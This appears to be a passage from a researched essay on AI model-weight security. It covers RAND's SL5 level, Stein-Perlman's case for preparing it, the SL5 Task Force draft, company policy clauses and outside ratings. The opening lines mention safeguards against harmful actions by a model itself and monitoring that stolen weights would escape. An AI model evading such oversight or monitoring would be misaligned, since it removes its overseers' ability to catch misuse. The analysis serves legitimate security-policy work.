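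OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to counter malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself, more than theft. Isolated networks also make theft harder, because they leave fewer ways to get data out. Still, anyone who stole the weights would have a model that can break into well-protected systems, without the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to catch misuse.

OpenAI's models have since moved closer to the capability that most worried Stein-Perlman. In September, GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of the bugs in a test built from OpenAI's own research experiments, just short of the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High in this area, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The 2025 framework defines High as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable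 mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline.

By itself, that rating requires only the High security standard. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for cybersecurity, which requires stronger protection, but a model that was excellent at research and less skilled at hacking would not qualify for that protection. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that by the time it reached High self-improvement, it would need to have made "significant progress" on the security investments required for Critical, but it did not specify those investments.

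## Is SL5 the right standard, and why are companies not planning for it?

Stein-Perlman asked for SL5 because he thought theft could erase the lead a careful developer needs to slow down for safety. This is a good reason to prepare for SL5, but rivals can also catch up without stealing anything, so SL5 would not be enough to protect that lead. Companies aren't planning for it mainly because a company that adopted it when its rivals didn't would fall behind.

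### The argument for SL5

Stein-Perlman gave the argument in a few sentences in his 2025 post. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, anyone who has its weights can use them to build better AI faster.
2. A rival that steals the weights catches up at once and can speed up its own research too.
3. The developer has then lost its lead, so if it slows down to work on safety, the rival overtakes it.
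4. The most capable states would make such a theft a top priority, and SL5 is the only RAND level meant to stop their top-priority operations.

He left the last step mostly implicit in 2025. In *What AI companies should do* (2024), he had written that such weights would be "among the most valuable and strategically important assets ever."

Suppose a developer's AI triples its rate of progress while a rival continues at the ordinary pace. The developer could spend eight months of every year on safety and still keep up, because the other four months would bring a full year's progress. If the rival stole the AI and had enough computing power to use it, the developer would no longer have those eight months to spare.

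Stein-Perlman's own estimate is that 10x AI, which speeds up a company's staff but doesn't give them more chips for their experiments, would triple the rate of progress. He gave no calculation, but a simple economic model can reproduce the estimate. In this model, the rate of progress is proportional to L^a × C^(1−a), where L is labour, C is computing power and a is the weight of labour. With C fixed, ten times the labour multiplies progress by 10^a, which equals 3 when a is about 0.48, so computing power has a slightly larger weight of 0.52. With these weights, Anthropic's threshold of twofold progress would require AI that makes staff about four times faster, and OpenAI's fivefold threshold would require AI that makes them about 29 times faster.

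### Preparing for SL5 without using it yet

Stein-Perlman did not want companies to operate under SL5 in 2025, because it would have slowed them down and was not yet necessary for their models. But he thought reaching SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive, so he asked for SL5 optionality, the ability to switch it on quickly when needed. He suggested starting with work that AI won't speed up much, such as physical changes to data centres. He also said he didn't know the details and was passing on impressions from conversations with security specialists.

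In his 2024 post, he wrote that a company should have the option to switch on "extreme security" within about three months, for at most about $10 billion plus $10 billion a year, while slowing research by no more than 75%. He offered these figures as examples of a reasonable limit, not as a cost forecast. He thought AI that massively speeds up research could appear as early as 2027, in which case companies should have this option before then.

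A 75% slowdown would be a serious disadvantage. If overall progress slowed by the same proportion, a company with 10x AI would advance at three quarters of the speed it had before getting that AI. A rival with the same AI and no such slowdown would advance four times as fast as that company.

Stein-Perlman defined "extreme security" as enough to defend against top-priority operations by top state actors. He called SL5 a weaker level that was reasonable to aim for at first, but probably insufficient once AI could massively accelerate research. By 2025 he was using SL5 itself as the target and criticising companies for not planning for it. He did not explain why he was asking for less than he had wanted a year earlier.

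The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has since begun to work out what SL5 would require in practice, and it published a first draft of a standard a year after its founding. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe protecting an AI lab close to fully automating AI research as a primary use for SL5, the same case Stein-Perlman considers. They worked with engineers from leading AI companies and list security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among their contributors, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

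The draft puts model development on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", where only tested and approved code can run and the speed at which data can leave is physically limited. Anyone who needs to move more data must carry it out on encrypted drives. The computers stand in shielded rooms built to US intelligence standards, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Staff are vetted at one of five levels, depending on their access.

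Experiments designed by AI would run outside the enclaves, with less review, so that research could stay fairly fast. But any work that needs direct access to the weights would have to happen inside an enclave, where researchers couldn't write code interactively. SL5 would therefore slow some safety research too, including mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to. Both targets are later than Stein-Perlman's. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it leaves major questions open, such as whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, companies probably won't reach SL5 before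 AI research is automated. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the earlier of the task force's target years.

### Could SL5 work, and would it be enough?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about what would stop a determined state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on output rates, which Anthropic and OpenAI now use in some form.

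If the optimists are right, companies can protect their weights more cheaply than RAND's SL5 list suggests. Stein-Perlman's goal would stay the same, because it concerns which attackers are stopped, whatever the measures used. If the pessimists are right, SL5 cannot achieve that goal, and developers would have to assume that a top state can steal any model they build. Safety would then depend on agreements between states or on not building the model. Good security would still limit how many other groups could steal it.

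RAND also warned that a single company may be unable to reach SL5 without government help. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if US national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to protect them. Nevo proposed starting with small prototypes that could run finished models but not train large new ones, followed by government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

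So it would be unreasonable to expect a company to promise SL5 on its own. But reaching SL5 would be long and difficult, which is also a reason to start early. RAND advised organisations that must climb several levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures while still working on the lower levels, and Stein-Perlman asked for much the same.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued against the view that protecting AI from states is hopeless or would slow research too much to be worthwhile (Brundage, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*). He agreed that attackers have large advantages, since they need to succeed only once, and that a company couldn't accept a security measure that slowed it by, say, 50%, well below Stein-Perlman's limit of 75%. But he thought protecting weights was realistic because, as RAND had said, they are large and few people need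 direct access to them. Companies could also share the cost of developing better protection, with help from governments.

Brundage pointed to other valuable things that people protect successfully, such as nuclear weapons and the secret keys behind secure websites. These examples show that strong security can coexist with practical use, but AI is harder to protect. A secret key is tiny and can stay inside one specialised device, while a leading model runs on many chips and constantly answers requests. Brundage acknowledged that confidential computing did not yet work at the scale of large commercial models. About a year later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the available chips, whose makers did not design them to withstand physical attacks.

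A harder problem for Stein-Perlman is that a rival can catch up without theft. It can train its own model, hire people who know the leader's methods, or use distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. He expected distillation to fall short in some cases and US export controls on chips to hold back Chinese companies, but he thought protecting most research secrets would be too costly. Stein-Perlman had also focused on weights and code, partly because extreme research secrecy would stop staff from talking to outsiders, which could harm their thinking.

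If the leading developer is only three months ahead, perfect security preserves only a three-month lead. Three months is worth more when AI has tripled the pace of research, but it is still short. In his 2024 plan, Stein-Perlman assumed that after building AI that can replace top scientists, developers might need five to ten years to make systems trustworthy enough to rely on. He wanted the US government to hold back more dangerous AI during that time. Secure weights would make such a plan easier to enforce, because there would be fewer stolen copies to control, but security alone couldn't provide that much time.

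### Why no company wants to go first

Stein-Perlman thought a company adopting SL5 alone would become less competitive, except perhaps as a partner for the US government. Nevo described the same race to the bottom and added that companies bear only part of the harm from poor security. For example, if a foreign state hides a flaw in a company's AI for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer.

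Stein-Perlman quoted a clause from each of the 2025 safety policies that let the company weaken its safeguards, or not adopt them, if other companies did not have similar ones.

| Company | When it might do so | Conditions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own; invest significantly in persuading the US government to act |
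| Google DeepMind | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | None |
| OpenAI | It rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk; announce the change; remain more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |

OpenAI set the strictest conditions, but its minimum depended on how well a rival protected its models, which OpenAI can't easily know. Google DeepMind's clause was the loosest. The company wrote only that adopting its own protocols "may depend" on what others did.

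In 2026 Anthropic made this reasoning central to its policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and that a lone pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It now promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the catastrophic risk, it will match their overall safety, delaying its own models if necessary.

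This argument is more convincing about pausing than about security. A company that keeps developing AI with weak security may lose its best model to the rivals it worries about. If the company is clearly ahead, strong security stops others from catching up by theft. If several companies have similar models, a thief can take the least protected one, so SL5 security at a single company achieves little.

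Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The reviewers wanted each company's promise to hold whatever its rivals did. The institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a possible pause, but only if several companies and countries stopped together.

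Stein-Perlman's more modest request was for each company to say what security would be appropriate if it had no competitors, admit when it was doing less, and call loudly for all leading developers to improve together. He expected companies that answered honestly to name SL5 for 10x AI.

Anthropic's 2026 policy comes close to this format because it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Under the policy, Anthropic's regular risk reports will discuss whether the company meets the recommended standards. But the policy recommends roughly SL4 for AI that automates research, which is less demanding than the answer Stein-Perlman expected.

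### How can outsiders check?

An agreement on security would also be hard to enforce. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners. Publishing full details could help attackers. In 2024 he had suggested that companies publish summaries by outside testers, without the sensitive parts. He had little evidence of this kind for his own ratings, which are based mainly on what companies wrote about themselves.

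His reading of the policies has some expert support. Nevo, who helped design RAND's scale, also criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass deaths, and OpenAI for not committing to any concrete security measures for comparable models.

The academic paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found little public evidence of weight security at the 16 companies that had made these commitments from 2023 onwards. It looked for cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights, using only what companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each with two of these three measures.

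A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection, not that a company had none. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own. A high score is also weak evidence that a company's protection is strong. OpenAI's 67% shows only that it had described two kinds of protection, so it doesn't conflict with the company's 0% on AI Lab Watch.

In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. It covers 37 indicators but doesn't grade weight security separately, so it can't be used to check Stein-Perlman's ratings.

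*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are broadly at SL3 in 2026. It says Anthropic has some measures closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved software to run. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data only partly match SL4, because they work through the network rather than through hardware. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman gave lower ratings, putting Google DeepMind at SL2 and OpenAI slightly above that. The companies may have improved since then, or the two assessments may apply the scale differently.

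A rating of SL3 may also be too high. The same analysis describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. It does not report that they took the weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against misuse of insiders' access.

New rules may give outsiders more to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to specify which attackers their security should stop, something OpenAI's 2025 standard did not do. An Illinois law, SB 315, also requires independent audits. The institute's reviewers warned that such rules will matter only if authorities enforce them rigorously.
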